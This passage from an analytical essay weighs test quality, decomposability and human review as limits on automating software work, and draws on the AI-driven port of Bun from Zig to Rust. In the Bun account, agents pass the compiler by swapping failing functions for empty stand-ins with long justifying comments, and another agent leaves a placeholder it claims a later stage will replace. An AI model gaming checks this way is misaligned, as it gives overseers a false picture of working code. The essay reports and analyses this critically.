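Liang's paper on the novelty bottleneck develops this idea furthest. It borrows from Amdahl's law, a result in computing. If part of a job has to run one step after another, then adding processors can never make the whole job faster than that part. Liang puts decisions that need human judgment in the place of the serial part. He divides human effort into saying what is wanted, checking the results, correcting errors, and splitting up the task, and sorts work into a grid:

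| | Few novel decisions | Many novel decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Routine bug fixes: effort stays roughly constant however large the job | A new algorithm with a test suite: effort grows with the job, at a reduced rate |
| Hard to check | Standard reports: effort grows because a person must review them | Frontier research, product strategy: effort grows fastest |

Liang claims that checks reduce the cost of novelty but cannot remove it, because even a perfect checker leaves someone having to say what is wanted. A job of *E* decisions, of which a share *ν* is novel, then costs at least *νE* in specification. But his formula for effort per decision, *ν*(1 − 0.8*v*) + 0.05(1 − *v*) + 0.02, doesn't match that reasoning. With perfect checks (*v* = 1) it becomes

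$$\frac{H}{E} = 0.2\,\nu + 0.02$$

Novelty still adds effort, so the broad claim holds, but the formula removes four fifths of that effort. By Liang's own argument, the effort of specification should not have shrunk at all. For a highly novel job with perfect checks (*ν* = 0.8), the formula gives 0.18, but it would give 0.82 if it kept the full specification effort. This reduction is the only reason that job nearly ties with a routine job without checks, which scores 0.17 either way. The model is therefore much weaker support than it first appears for the idea that novelty and poor checks can look alike from outside.

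Another simulation in the same paper does count the full human effort. In it, 30% of decisions are novel, and a weak agent needs 0.84 units of human effort per decision. A better agent, which makes fewer errors and catches 80% of them, needs 0.36. Specification accounts for 0.30 in both cases, so nearly all the reduction comes from less checking and correcting.

The number of possible answers determines which version is closer to the truth. If a decision has four possible answers, an agent with a perfect checker needs at most three rejections to find the right one, and nobody has to specify it. If there are a million, each rejection barely narrows the choice. Liang's argument fits the second case, but his formula is closer to the first. In a migration, the agent often needs neither guesses nor instructions because it can look up the answer in the old program. The old program therefore reduces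 the number of novel decisions, which is different from making them easier to check.

"Novelty" also has two meanings here. Liang counts a decision as novel if the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants, while Greenblatt means that the task needs an idea that isn't already on the internet. The rule for refunding a half-paid coat is novel in the first sense, but such a rule is easy to invent. A much faster way to search the shop's records may be novel only in the second sense, since everyone agrees on the goal but nobody knows how to reach it. A working original answers most questions about what people want, but it helps less when the new platform lacks something the original relied on and the agent has to invent a substitute.

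Liang's empirical support is thin. He cites results from 2025 in which agents solved 65 to 75% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of mostly short repairs to public software. Agents solved 19 to 21% of the tasks in SWE-EVO, which he describes as novel. The SWE-EVO tasks also involve changing several files, so their size could explain some or all of the gap.

### Where the two views part

A concurrent system, which performs several operations at once on shared data, would make a good test of whether checks or decomposability matter more. If two employees refund the same coat at the same moment, for example, the payment service must pay the customer only once. An edit that looks right by itself can break something far away, so people who don't know the system can't easily work on it in short stints. Greenblatt lists concurrent systems, along with software that relies heavily on algorithms,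 as substantially harder to build in small increments. If checks decide the order of automation, agents should manage a well-tested concurrent system about as early as an ordinary one of the same size with equally good tests, but much later if decomposability matters more. The comparison requires unusually good tests, because a fault that depends on timing may show up in only one run out of thousands. An experimenter would have to control the timing and replay it exactly, since a poor result might otherwise only reflect poor checks.

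The two views make different predictions about repetitive work without tests. A company might want to replace an outdated command in 2,000 files that no test covers, after its programmers have already done ten of them as examples. The rival view predicts that agents will soon do this with little help, whereas the verifiability view predicts that they will need people to review the files for much longer. A defender of the verifiability view could reply that agents can vote on each file and that a vote is a check too. To distinguish the two views, a forecaster would have to count only checks that exist independently of the agents, such as compilers, tests and the old program.

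An experimenter could also hide the original program from one of two agents. The first agent would read and run the original as usual, while the second would see only whether its own results passed the same tests and the same comparisons with the original. If the second agent did almost as well, the original would matter mainly as a checker. If it did far worse, much of the success at migration would come from having something to copy.

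Researchers can measure how easily a project splits into small steps before they know how well agents will do on it. They could have each programmer work for one day, pass only the code and short notes to the next, and measure how much extra labor the project takes. If the rival view is right, then among projects with equally good tests, agents would first become autonomous on those where handovers add the least labor. More training on checkable work would also help less on projects where handovers add a lot of labor, even if those projects have excellent test suites.

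## The view that human review and responsibility decide what is handed over

On this view, people first hand over jobs where a person can easily check the result and somebody is willing to take responsibility for it. Good tests and small steps help explain which jobs an agent can finish, but the owners of the payment service must also decide whether to let the agent's version charge real customers. If it charges someone twice, the customer will complain to the shop.

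### The cost of doing and the cost of verifying

The economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu build a model of this idea in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that as agents get cheaper, the human time needed to verify their work becomes the scarce resource. In their model, an agent can safely take over a task only if

$$c_A < w \quad \text{and} \quad c_H < B$$

Here *c_A* is the cost of having the agent do the task, and *w* is the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. The cost of having a person verify the result is *c_H*, and *B* is the verification budget, the most the owner would pay for that assurance. The agent's cost falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verification depends on people:

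$$c_H = \frac{w\,t}{S}$$

In this formula, *w* is the reviewer's wage and *S* is the reviewer's experience. The feedback latency *t* is the time before anyone can tell whether the result was right, which is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome.

The following numbers are invented. A programmer and a reviewer each cost $100 an hour. The programmer would need 40 hours for either the Java upgrade or the rules for missed installments. The reviewer has an experience of 4, so she needs only a quarter of the usual time to judge a result.

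| | Java upgrade | Rules for missed installments |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a programmer | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Cost of the agent | $200 | $200 |
| Time until mistakes show | 20 hours | 1,000 working hours |
| Cost to verify | 100 × 20 / 4 = $500 | 100 × 1,000 / 4 = $25,000 |
| Verification budget | $2,000 | $2,000 |

The agent is cheap in both cases, but only the upgrade meets both conditions. A reviewer with twice the experience might not help. If she charged $250 an hour, she would cost $31,250 for the installment rules, because her wage has risen more than her speed.

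Catalini and colleagues count a full wage for months in which nobody is reading anything, which seems odd. They justify this by saying that the reviewer stays responsible until the outcome is known, so the owners are paying for risk as well as reading time. But their formula leaves out how likely a mistake is and how much damage it would do, and both should affect the price of risk. A spelling error on a help page and a bug that charges customers twice cost the same to verify if both take a month to surface. The formula is more useful for ranking tasks by how long their mistakes stay hidden than for estimating what review costs.

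The model also doesn't include the sum of the two costs. If the agent costs $200, verification costs $4,500 and the budget is $5,000, both conditions hold, but the owners would save $700 by paying $4,000 for a programmer whose work they trust without review.

### Easy and shaky verification

In the paper's terms, verification is easy when checking a result takes much less effort than fully understanding how it came about. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how the AI found it. Verification is shaky when people can produce something before they can tell whether it is safe. The paper's examples include thalidomide, which chemists made before biologists could verify its long-term side effects, and the complex debt securities that banks sold before the 2008 crash.

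One project can include both work that is easy to verify and work that is hard to verify. When a team replaces a payment service, it can easily check the new service against the old one on a day's recorded payments. That check is unreliable for cases missing from the recording, such as a type of refund that customers request only after Christmas.

Once a check is automated, as with a test suite, in the model it counts as part of doing the work rather than as verification. Human verification is whatever checking remains after the automated checks have run. This is the main difference from the verifiability view. A checker can be good enough to train an agent and help it correct its mistakes, but not good enough for anyone to risk a business on its results.

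Suppose that 1% of the upgrades that pass all the tests contain an error that would cost the shop $1 million. The expected loss is $10,000 per upgrade, while the agent saves only $3,800 compared with a programmer. If the owners trust the programmer not to make this error, they should not hand the job over. Now suppose that the tests and what the agent can do without help are the same, but the job is a hobby project where the error costs $100. The expected loss is then $1, and handing the job over is sensible.

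Responsibility can also shift from the buyer to the seller without any improvement in the agent or the tests. Catalini and colleagues expect software companies to start selling guaranteed outcomes, where the seller pays if the agent fails. A shop with such a guarantee might hand over its upgrade to the agent immediately.

Tasks like the installment rules fall into what the economists call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where automation is cheap but verification is too expensive, and they expect many firms to use agents there anyway. A firm gets all the savings from skipping verification, but customers and others may bear much of the harm. Review therefore limits what a firm hands over to agents only if the firm has to pay for its mistakes. The economists expect firms to hire expert reviewers where failure is costly to the firms themselves, as in healthcare, finance and defense.

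### A company that doubled its output

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied how review changed when a company suddenly produced much more code. They followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a proposed change that a programmer submits for review.) The firm paid for AI coding tools without usage limits.

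The researchers based their estimates on the 564 developers with at least three active months. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This removes the effects of lasting differences between developers, and the stricter version also removes the effects of anything that affected everyone in a given month.

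| | Before the increase | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests written per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Developers wrote 2.09 times as many pull requests as before. The researchers attribute only part of this increase, a factor of about 1.46, to the developers' own use of AI. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, also rose per developer but fell slightly as a share of all pull requests.

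The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. After adjusting for size, pull requests that the firm labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month. Review became a bottleneck, and the firm dealt with this by having people read less. This fits the economists' prediction that firms will ration verification when they can't keep up. It counts against the stronger claim that human review decides what gets handed over, because the work at this firm went ahead with less review.

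Human review may have dropped for reasons other than lack of time. The firm may have trusted its AI reviewers enough to cut human review even if people had had time for it. The firm also measured its target in merged pull requests, which gave everyone a reason to approve quickly. The AI-written changes may have taken longer to review because they were more complicated in ways that their size doesn't reflect.

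The increase in output is uncertain too, because developers chose when to start using AI and may have changed other habits at the same time. Their output was flat before they started, so an earlier trend is less likely to explain the increase. The estimated average effect of adoption ranges from about 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and the two lowest estimates are not significant at the 5% level.

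The revert figures are reassuring only about mistakes that people noticed quickly. He and colleagues point out that reverts miss many defects and don't measure how hard the code will be to maintain. Most errors with a long feedback latency, the expensive ones in the economists' model, would not have shown up yet.

### Review at other organizations

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organizations, finds a smaller difference. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. Among the contributors the study calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to about 40% in repositories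 that stayed active throughout. The rate was already low before agents came into use, so agents can't explain all of the difference between these contributors and everyone else.

The evidence on delays is mixed. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from all five agents merged faster on average than human ones, but those from four of the agents drew more comments. One likely reason for the faster merges is that people give agents smaller and better-defined jobs.

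*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source software, contributors who owned little of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. If responsibility limited delegation everywhere, those contributors should have received the most scrutiny, because they have little stake in the project. Most AI-assisted pull requests closed without any explicit review. The changes may have been minor, however. Open-source volunteers also rarely have to compensate anyone for a mistake, and the economists' model predicts little verification when the people in charge lose so little from mistakes.

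### From writing code to shipping it

A merged change may still never reach a user. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because current non-adopters might be using AI privately. They compared how the two developers' output changed over the 30 weeks after adoption.

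By the last ten of those weeks, AI tools had raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%. The number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50%, and releases (versions packaged for users) rose by 30%. The 180% is the sum of separate estimates for autocomplete (36%), agents that work alongside the developer (109%), and agents that work alone (34%). The figure for releases excludes agents that work alone, because they can't publish a release themselves. Without those agents, commits still rose by roughly 145%, far more than the 30% for releases.

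The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps have become more common since mid-2025 on three of them, with little change on the fourth. Judging by downloads or the number of ratings, total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap between commits and releases by human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows. At zero, extra code would be useless without more human work, while well above one, it could largely replace that work. When the elasticity *σ* is below one, even an unlimited supply of code can multiply the output of the next stage by at most

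$$(1-\theta)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

where *θ* is the percentage by which that output rises when the amount of code rises by 1%. If *θ* were 0.5 (an invented value), the limit would be about 1.26. Free and unlimited code would then raise output by only 26% if people did no more of the remaining work.

The researchers chose 0.25 because it fits the decline from code to releases, so it isn't independent evidence for the explanation. The human work in their model includes design and coordination as well as review, so a team that can't decide what to build next would produce the same pattern as a team with too few reviewers.

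Some of the gap could have causes other than a bottleneck. AI tools write wordier code, so some of the extra activity may not be extra work. Releases take time, and their number was still rising gradually after adoption. Developers may also put more into each release. Some may have adopted AI at the start of a busy period, which would inflate the rise in commits. To check this, the researchers applied the same method to two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23%, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of the increase.

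The download figures are even weaker evidence about review. New apps may be worse than before, or users may be slow to find them, and the study doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also covers only public code on GitHub, so it leaves out most of the company software for which somebody is legally responsible.

### Whether better checkers make review cheaper

Supporters of the verifiability view can reply that better checkers also make human review cheaper. In the million-dollar example, if better tests reduced the share of passing upgrades that are bad from 1% to 0.1%, the expected loss would fall from $10,000 to $1,000, and handing over the job would be worth it. In the economists' formula, the cost of verification would likewise fall from $500 to $50 if better tests revealed mistakes in the upgrade after 2 hours instead of 20.

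This matters most for large migrations. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need 2,000 hours to read a million-line change like the one at Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. The people responsible therefore have to rely heavily on checks. But checks don't replace all of a reviewer's judgment, and maintainers reject some code that passes every test.

The results from He and colleagues partly fit the reply, since automated review replaced much of the human review and reverts did not become more common. But most of this review came from AI reviewers, not from tests or comparisons with a working original. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the code. Verification would then seem to take less work while more wrong results got through.

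The human review that remained at the firm did not get faster. Among merged changes that a person had commented on, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the surge. If checkers had made human review easier, these times should have fallen, unless people now commented only on the hardest changes.

AI adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. Better tests in the newer repositories could explain the difference, but so could their more modern technology. The study didn't measure test quality. Demirer and colleagues didn't compare well-tested and poorly tested projects either, so the reply is plausible but neither study tests it.

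A company could check whether the reply is right by adding tests to a random half of its projects while keeping the same agent throughout. If it is right, reviewers should spend less time on each change in those projects and let the agent merge more changes unread. The company could also leave the tests unchanged and buy a guarantee against losses for a random half of its migrations. If managers then handed over more of those migrations, responsibility must have been limiting what they handed over, because the agent and the checks would be the same.

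## Do migrations go further where the checks are stronger?

In May 2026, AI agents translated the JavaScript tool Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust in eleven days. This is the fullest public case of a large migration by agents. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and ran the port. Sumner works for Anthropic, which has owned Bun since December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5, so his account also advertises his employer's product. He discloses the connection at the start of *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026).

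### Why Bun was easy to check

Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Zig programmers have to specify when the program should release memory. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory, and if it releases something too early or twice, it can crash. Bun had many such bugs, partly because its code has to keep Zig's manual memory management consistent with JavaScript's automatic memory management. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many programs that would misuse it. After the port, the compiler would therefore catch many of the mistakes that the Bun team had been trying to catch with tests and careful reading.

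The team had written Bun's tests in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they work whichever language Bun itself is written in. If the tests had been in Zig, the agents would have had to translate them too, and could have made the same mistake in the program and its tests. On one version of Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests, which make almost 1.4 million comparisons.

Sumner also asked for Rust code that looked like a line-by-line translation of the Zig, with improvements left until after the release. This made the port easier to check, because a reviewer could read the two versions side by side, but it also left the agents with fewer decisions to make. Like the Java upgrade, the port therefore doesn't show whether strong checks matter more than a working original and little need for new ideas.

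### From porting guide to merge

Sumner first talked to Claude for about three hours about how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a porting guide. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely describes the guide as a 600-line file of rules that make sense to a Rust expert. One rule banned Rust's standard tools for handling files and networks, because Bun has its own. Agents then studied the data structures in the Zig code to work out how long each piece of memory had to last, and recorded the answers in a table. Two other agents challenged each answer, and Sumner read through the guide and the table himself.

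He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two compared the result with the original and the guide, and a fourth applied their corrections.

The full run went wrong after about two minutes. The agents shared one copy of the project, and some ran Git version-control commands that hid or erased the others' changes. Sumner had Claude ban those commands in the instructions, then split the work among four copies of the project, with sixteen agents on each. At their fastest, they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. They were not allowed to compile the code because that was too slow. Two reviewing agents checked every line, but none of the code worked when the translation was finished.

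The next check was the compiler. Sumner wanted to divide the program into about 100 packages, so agents first had to untangle packages that depended on each other in circles. This revealed about 16,000 errors, which the agents fixed package by package. Some agents got code to compile by replacing the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, often with a long comment defending the workaround. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. According to Gergely, the agents fixed compiler errors on their own from midnight until 11:30 in the morning, while Sumner and his team got some sleep.

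The next step was to run the tests, some of which fill the disk or start about 10,000 processes. The machine crashed several times even after Sumner had limited what each test could use. On the first run on Bun's test servers, 972 of roughly 4,170 test files failed, and two days later 23 did. On May 14, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports. Sumner checked that the tests were running and that nobody had switched any off, tried some commands by hand, and then merged the port.

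One group of failures shows that a test can also reject an improvement. The test gave Bun a file with 25,000 layers of nesting and passed only if Bun returned an error message. The Rust version used less memory per layer, so it read the file without an error and failed the test.

Sumner puts the cost of the port at about $165,000 in computing at Anthropic's public prices. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, with no time for other work on Bun, so in practice nobody would have done it.

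### Bugs that compiled

The agents that reviewed code in the port ran the same model as the agents that wrote it. Each reviewer saw only the proposed change, not the author's reasoning, and was told to assume the change was wrong. Sumner gives three examples of bugs the reviewers caught in code that compiled and looked plausible.

In one of them, Bun had to close a pipe, a channel for exchanging data with another program. Bun does this through libuv, a C library that keeps the pipe's memory address and finishes closing the pipe a moment later. The translated code passed the pipe to libuv and moved on, and Rust automatically freed the pipe's memory because the code no longer seemed to need it. When libuv finished closing the pipe, it would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The Rust compiler could not detect this because it cannot determine how long a C library will keep an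 address. The fix was to stop Rust from freeing the memory automatically.

The port was supposed to eliminate this type of bug, but here the automatic release that prevents it elsewhere caused it. The example suggests that AI reviewers can find mistakes that a compiler can't. The 16,000 compiler errors suggest that a compiler also finds mistakes that reviewers miss, though the comparison is a little unfair because the reviewers weren't allowed to compile either. Sumner gives no figures for how many bugs the reviewers missed or how often they raised false alarms, so it is hard to say how much they contributed. They are also less independent of the agents they reviewed than a compiler is.

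### How much of the work was Sumner's

Sumner spent most of the eleven days watching the agents, reading their output and having Claude change the instructions when something went wrong. He also read a lot of the new code next to the old. He tried to avoid correcting the code by hand, and when a mistake recurred, he changed the process that produced it.

*Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the port's history, attributes 88 of the 6,755 commits (1.3%) to Sumner himself. It identifies them by time zone, since commits from his computer carry Pacific time and those from the agents' machines carry universal time. The count probably understates his part, because he could redirect 64 agents with one sentence of new instructions that would not appear as a commit. It could also overstate his part, since he may have run an agent on his own computer.

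The same analysis probably overstates how much Zig code is left to translate. It counts 113 Zig files, including central parts such as the web server, as still waiting for translation because no Rust file of the same name sits beside them. But the Zig code no longer compiles as part of Bun, and the Rust version passes the tests, so most of those files' contents must be in the Rust code under other names.

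If Sumner is right that three engineers would have needed a year, one engineer's eleven days are about a hundredth of that in human time. This leaves out the colleagues who worked on the code between the merge and the release, but the saving is still very large. However, someone who knew the project well was on hand to help the agents nearly every day, and without him they would have spent a long time erasing each other's work.

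### Kelley's objections

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, published a reply to Sumner's account the next day. He has reasons to be unhappy with Bun, which used to give $60,000 a year to the foundation behind Zig. But he knows the code, and he concedes that he hadn't thought the technology was capable of such a port.

Kelley's best objection, in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), is to ask how a test suite that let so many bugs through in the Zig version could be good enough to approve a million new lines that nobody had reviewed. Part of the answer is that the tests only had to show that the new Bun behaved like the old one, bugs included. A suite can be good at that without being good at finding old bugs. The Rust compiler also catches some of what the tests missed.

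Still, the objection has some force. The tests had been worst at catching memory bugs, and the pipe shows that the agents could introduce new ones. The compiler's protection also has gaps, because code in sections marked "unsafe" may do things that the compiler can't verify. These sections made up about 4% of Bun's Rust code when Sumner wrote. Agents reviewed all of the code and Sumner read a good deal of it, so Kelley goes too far in calling it unreviewed, but he presumably meant that people had not reviewed most of it.

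Kelley also disputes how much Rust contributed to the improvements Sumner reports. Sumner credits a 2–5% speed gain to a way of optimizing code across languages, which Kelley says Zig had supported all along. Bun's program file also shrank by about 20% on Linux and Windows, but Kelley says most of the work behind this had nothing to do with Rust. Sumner's figures partly support this, since the port itself saved 6.8 MB on Linux and other work accounted for the rest of the drop from 88 MB to 70 MB. Kelley argues more broadly that projects in any language get rid of bugs by spending time on them, and that Bun had not done so.

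The two also disagree about how well Bun's team had tested the old version, and nobody has settled the question publicly. Sumner says the team had been fuzzing it around the clock, which means running it on random input to try to make it crash. Kelley says Bun's developers told his team they weren't fuzzing anything.

### After the merge

By July 8, people had found 19 regressions from the port, meaning things that had worked in the Zig version and no longer did, and the team had fixed them all. According to Sumner, most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

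One of them involved an assertion, a line that stops the program if something that should be true isn't. In Bun's Zig code, the assertion also added a file to a list. Agents translated it into a Rust assertion that is left out of the version users receive, so in that version the file was never added. The developers' version worked, so no test of it could have revealed the mistake. In another case, an agent put in a temporary number and left a comment saying that a later stage would replace it. No later stage did, and Bun could then store only about 270,000 long file names, fewer than some real projects have, instead of 8.4 million.

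The agents had fixed every failure that the tests revealed, so these mistakes were, as expected, in places the tests didn't reach. The low number of known regressions in a program of this size is more informative. Either the tests covered nearly everything that matters, or the agents also translated most of the untested behavior correctly. In the second case, much of the success that the verifiability view attributes to checks came from having an original to copy. Measuring how much of the Zig code the tests exercised would help to decide between these explanations.

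Anthropic shipped the port to users in Claude Code on June 17, before Bun released it, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed." In *9 posts tagged “bun”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that he checked the copy of Claude Code on his own computer and found the names of 563 Rust files and the number of a Bun version that the team had not yet released.

Prisma, a company that hosts other people's programs on Bun, tested the port for two faults it had encountered in the old version. One was a memory leak. A script that repeatedly read the same stored file used more than 900 MiB of memory after about 96 rounds on the old Bun, but peaked at roughly 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds on the new one. The other fault appeared when Prisma paused and resumed a program. The old Bun kept treating the program's dead database connections as live, so new requests waited forever, but the new Bun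 recovered in Prisma's tests.

Prisma then launched its product on the unfinished version within months of the merge, relying on a million lines written by agents. It could do this because it had its own way of checking what mattered to its business. Prisma claims only that the port behaved better under its conditions, and it has an interest in Bun's reputation because its product depends on Bun.

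Other users had to wait for the first stable release in Rust, Bun 1.4, which came out on August 20, 98 days after the merge. In June, Sumner had promised it for July 7. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen lists a series of missed dates and calls this the longest gap between stable releases since 2022. He also counts more than 5,000 open pull requests, which would fit the view that people's capacity to review and decide now limits the project. But the team did more during the delay than check the port. In *Bun 1.4* (2026), it lists many new features and says the release fixes over 2,900 issues.

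This also makes later bugs hard to trace to the port. *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), which appeared two weeks later, fixed at least eight regressions from 1.4. For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less could time out early, and the end of a download could be lost if the server closed the connection while Bun was still sending data. The port could have caused these regressions, but so could any of the new features. Version 1.4.2 then fixed two regressions introduced in 1.4.1, which suggests that ordinary development was also producing them.

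OpenNET's *Представлены Buz и Cruller, форки JavaScript-платформы Bun, продолжающие развитие на языке Zig*, a Russian-language news report, describes two projects by programmers who preferred to stay with Zig and continue from the old code. Buz's developer opposes the use of AI but plans to clean up about 600,000 lines with it, because he considers doing this by hand unrealistic. He also wants Buz to pass all the new tests that the Bun team writes for the Rust version, so the same tests may end up guiding work in both languages. Cruller's developers use AI only as an aid, and people make the design decisions and review the code. Cruller is 18% smaller than the last Zig version of Bun, which gives some support to Kelley's point about size, though it also leaves out large parts of Bun, such as the package manager.

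### Google's migrations

Google's published migrations are closer to what most companies do, with AI writing most of the code and engineers involved in each change. *Migrating Code at Scale with LLMs at Google* (Ziftci et al., 2025) describes 39 migrations that three developers carried out over twelve months. A language model generated about 74% of the 595 code changes and 69% of the 93,574 individual edits. The developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier manual migrations. They still had to make the remaining edits and get the changes through review.

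The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of autonomy. If an engineer has to read every edit to find the 31% that need a person, the work may still take her half as long as it would without AI, as it did here. Sumner made far fewer decisions about individual lines because he relied on tests and reviewing agents to check them.

*How Is Google Using AI for Internal Code Migrations?* (Nikolov et al., 2025) describes a migration with weaker checks. Google's engineers wanted to move old tests to a newer version of JUnit, a tool for testing Java programs, so the code they had to change was the tests themselves. An engineer can check that a converted test still runs and passes, but a test that no longer checks anything also passes. With AI, the team converted 5,359 files in three months, and about 87% of the AI-generated code was committed unchanged.

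That share is at least as high as those in the better-checked migrations, although the verifiability view implies it should be lower. However, the figures measure different things, and converting tests is very repetitive. The share could also be high because reviewers had no easy way to notice errors.

Google has also been moving its software from x86 processors to Arm processors, which use a different set of instructions. The checks are strong because engineers can compile each program for the new processor and run its existing tests there. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (2025) covers nearly 40,000 commits from this effort. Google built an agent to repair programs that failed, and in an early trial it got the failing tests to pass in about 30% of 245 past cases. Models have improved a lot since then, but at the time strong checks were not enough for the agent to repair most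 failures.

### Why better checks can make an agent look worse

In the Java benchmarks *FreshBrew* and *ScarfBench*, many more of the agents' migrations compiled than passed every check. Success rates fell because the stricter checks found more mistakes in the same work, so the drop doesn't contradict the hypothesis.

A check has two effects that are easy to confuse. It helps the agent find and correct mistakes, which raises the number of good results, and it prevents bad results from counting as successes, which lowers the score. As an invented example, suppose an agent upgrades 100 well-tested projects and 100 poorly tested ones, and its first attempt is right in 60 of each. The good tests catch every mistake, and the poor ones catch half. The agent fixes half of the mistakes that the tests catch.

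| | Good tests | Poor tests |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the first attempt | 60 | 60 |
| Mistakes the tests catch | 40 | 20 |
| Mistakes the agent then fixes | 20 | 10 |
| Upgrades that are right in the end | 80 | 70 |
| Upgrades that pass the tests | 80 | 90 |

The agent does better work on the well-tested projects but scores higher on the others, because 20 of the 90 passes there are wrong. A company that looked only at its own test results would conclude that agents do better without good tests. Along with project size, this may help explain why success in *FreshBrew* fell as the number of tests rose. To measure the real effect, a researcher would have to judge both groups by the same thorough tests, hidden from the agents.

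The benchmarks don't compare migrations with stronger and weaker checks. *FreshBrew* kept only the better-tested projects, so it has no results for the old, barely tested software that many companies most want to replace. Benchmarks that select projects this way mostly measure how agents do where the checks are decent.

*MigrationBench* (2025), a set of Java upgrades from researchers at Amazon, shows how much results can vary when the checks stay roughly the same. An agent based on a 2024 model succeeded on 62% of 300 selected projects when it only had to move them to a newer version of Java, but on 27% when it also had to update all their libraries to the latest major versions. Both tasks are checked by compiling the project and running its own tests, so the second is not much harder to check, but it requires many more changes, which can interfere with each other.

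### More autonomy, or better-documented success?

Bun provides some evidence that checks reduce the need for help. The agents used the compiler and the tests to locate about 16,000 errors and 972 failing test files, which no person could have done in eleven days. The agents were also fixing compiler errors during their longest known stretch of working alone. As in the example of the 500 edits, an agent could fix and recheck the errors in small pieces.

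Yet the agents had already translated the whole program without any compiler or tests. They went as far without a working check as with one, in that they finished the job they had been given, but the code didn't run. When Sumner had to step in, it was often because of problems that better tests would not have prevented, such as agents erasing each other's changes or a machine running out of disk space. One check, the compiler, even led the agents to write the empty stand-ins, which were the easiest way to satisfy it.

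Poor checks therefore may not stop an agent, but may leave a person with more errors to find and repair afterwards. Stronger checks probably do increase autonomy if that means completing a usable result without help. They may make little difference if it means how long an agent works before someone intervenes. By that measure, an agent with poor checks may even seem more autonomous, because no one sees a reason to intervene.

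Gergely concludes that a company could repeat the Bun port if it has a motivated engineer who knows the code, an extremely robust test suite and money to spend on computing. This is sensible advice, but one success can't show that all three are necessary, since nobody tried to port Bun with, for example, half of its tests missing. Gergely also quotes the software entrepreneur Mitchell Hashimoto, who thinks from experience that Fable is at its best on "hard, focused tasks with clear reward functions", which agrees with the verifiability view.

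Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, thinks it undervalues the achievement to say the port was easy because the agents had an original to compare with. He thinks AI can produce very complex software whenever people can build a system to verify it and give proper direction. The Bun port is weak evidence for so broad a claim, since the team had spent years building both the original and its tests. A company with an undocumented billing program from the 1990s and no tests also has an original, and could create some of the missing checks by recording what the program does with real bills. If agents migrated such programs nearly as well as Bun, the original would matter more than the tests that came with it.

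The migrations published so far show that agents with strong checks can do very large jobs with little human time. Strong checks also make that success much easier to document. The migrations don't show how much less the same agents would have achieved with weak checks. There is reasonably good evidence that checks improve the result, because the errors that agents fixed in Bun were real, but almost no evidence that well-tested migrations became autonomous earlier than comparable untested ones.

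## Do other kinds of software work follow the same order?

The agents that ported Bun could read every line of the program they were replacing. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research organization Epoch AI developed with METR and released in June 2026, an agent has to rebuild a whole program from its documentation, some example tests, and a copy that it can run but not read. If agents do well at this, having code to translate line by line can't fully explain their success at migrations.

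### Rebuilding programs from the outside

MirrorCode covers 25 programs that people use by typing commands, including file utilities, compression tools and interpreters, which run code written in another language. An agent rebuilding a calendar program, for example, can enter any date, see what the original prints, and adjust its own version until the two match. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and on average the agent can run about two thirds of them without limit. Epoch AI hides the rest because an agent that saw every test could pass by storing a table of the answers. The agent solves a task only if its program's output exactly matches the original's on every test, visible and hidden.

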